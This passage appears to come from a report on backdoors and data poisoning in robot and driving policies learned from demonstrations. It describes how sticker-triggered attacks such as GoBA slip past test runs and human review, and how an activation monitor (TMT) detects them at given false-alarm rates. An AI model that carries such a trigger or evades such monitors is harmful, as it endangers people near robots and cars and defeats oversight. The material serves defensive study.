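One of the experiments involved something like a weak, accidental backdoor. A robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the training data, horizontal pulls occurred more often with a white background. The robot therefore often pulled horizontally when it saw white, even with a book on top, and succeeded only 44% of the time. Removing the demonstrations that *CUPID* selected raised the success rate to 84%.

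This worked because the test runs had a white background. If no test run includes an attacker's sticker, the poisoned recordings will not appear to cause any failures. The method needed only 25 test runs for each real-robot task, and its rankings in simulation stabilized after 25 to 100 runs. A rare trigger could easily be absent from so few. The calculation also takes about as much computation as training the policy.

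The ranking is better suited to guiding review than to automatic deletion. On one simulated task, Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On a task with a real arm, measures of demonstration quality gave higher scores to a strategy that failed when the weight inside a bin shifted than to a more varied strategy that worked. The most useful data didn't always get the highest human quality ratings either.

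If an attacker takes over only when a certain sticker is in view and braking is the correct action, neither reviewers nor an outcome check would flag the takeovers. A company might then have to detect the backdoor after training. *TMT* (2026) describes a monitor that learns the pattern of a VLA's internal activity during normal runs and raises an alarm when the activity departs from it.

The monitor was trained on three simulated tasks and tested on others. For GoBA, the attack triggered by a physical object, it detected 83.4% of triggered runs and gave false alarms in 8.6% of normal ones. For two other attacks, it detected 100% and 73.6% of triggered runs with almost no false alarms. If GoBA's trigger appeared in one run in 1,000, the monitor would give about 100 false alarms for each real one. That might be tolerable if an alarm only paused a robot arm, but not if it stopped a car on a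 highway. The monitor also needs a clean reference set of trusted normal runs.

### When there is no takeover to review

When an operator withholds a takeover, there is no correction to relabel, weight or replay. The evidence is somewhere in the ordinary driving data, which is far larger than the set of corrections. If a fleet records a million hours (60 million minutes) of driving a month and five of those minutes contain a withheld takeover, reviewers who watch 10,000 random minutes have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing one.

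Training can at least avoid treating an operator's failure to intervene as approval. HG-DAgger does this by discarding the robot's own actions. Fang and colleagues' method gives the robot's actions in failed runs a weight of zero, whether or not anyone intervened. If a run succeeds after a takeover, the method doesn't credit the robot's earlier actions with that success. This works for a task with a clear result, such as closing a pouch, but a car can pass a fallen cyclist too fast, hit nobody and still complete its trip successfully.

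Automatic checks could narrow the search. A company could apply its distance and braking rules to all driving, not just to takeovers, and send reviewers every case where the car broke a rule and nobody intervened. Kelly and colleagues' measure of doubt could also flag moments when the policy was in an unfamiliar situation. If these checks flagged one minute in 10,000, reviewers would have 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, to watch each month. The checks would still miss any fault that broke no rule and occurred when the measure of doubt was low.

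The company could also test remote operators and robot teleoperators by occasionally showing them a simulated or harmless failure and recording whether they step in. This does test the person, but it produces evidence about withheld takeovers that ordinary logs lack. An operator who ignored every failure would soon be easy to identify. But if an operator ignored only one of 50 kinds of failure, a test covering ten of them would have only a 20% chance of including that one.
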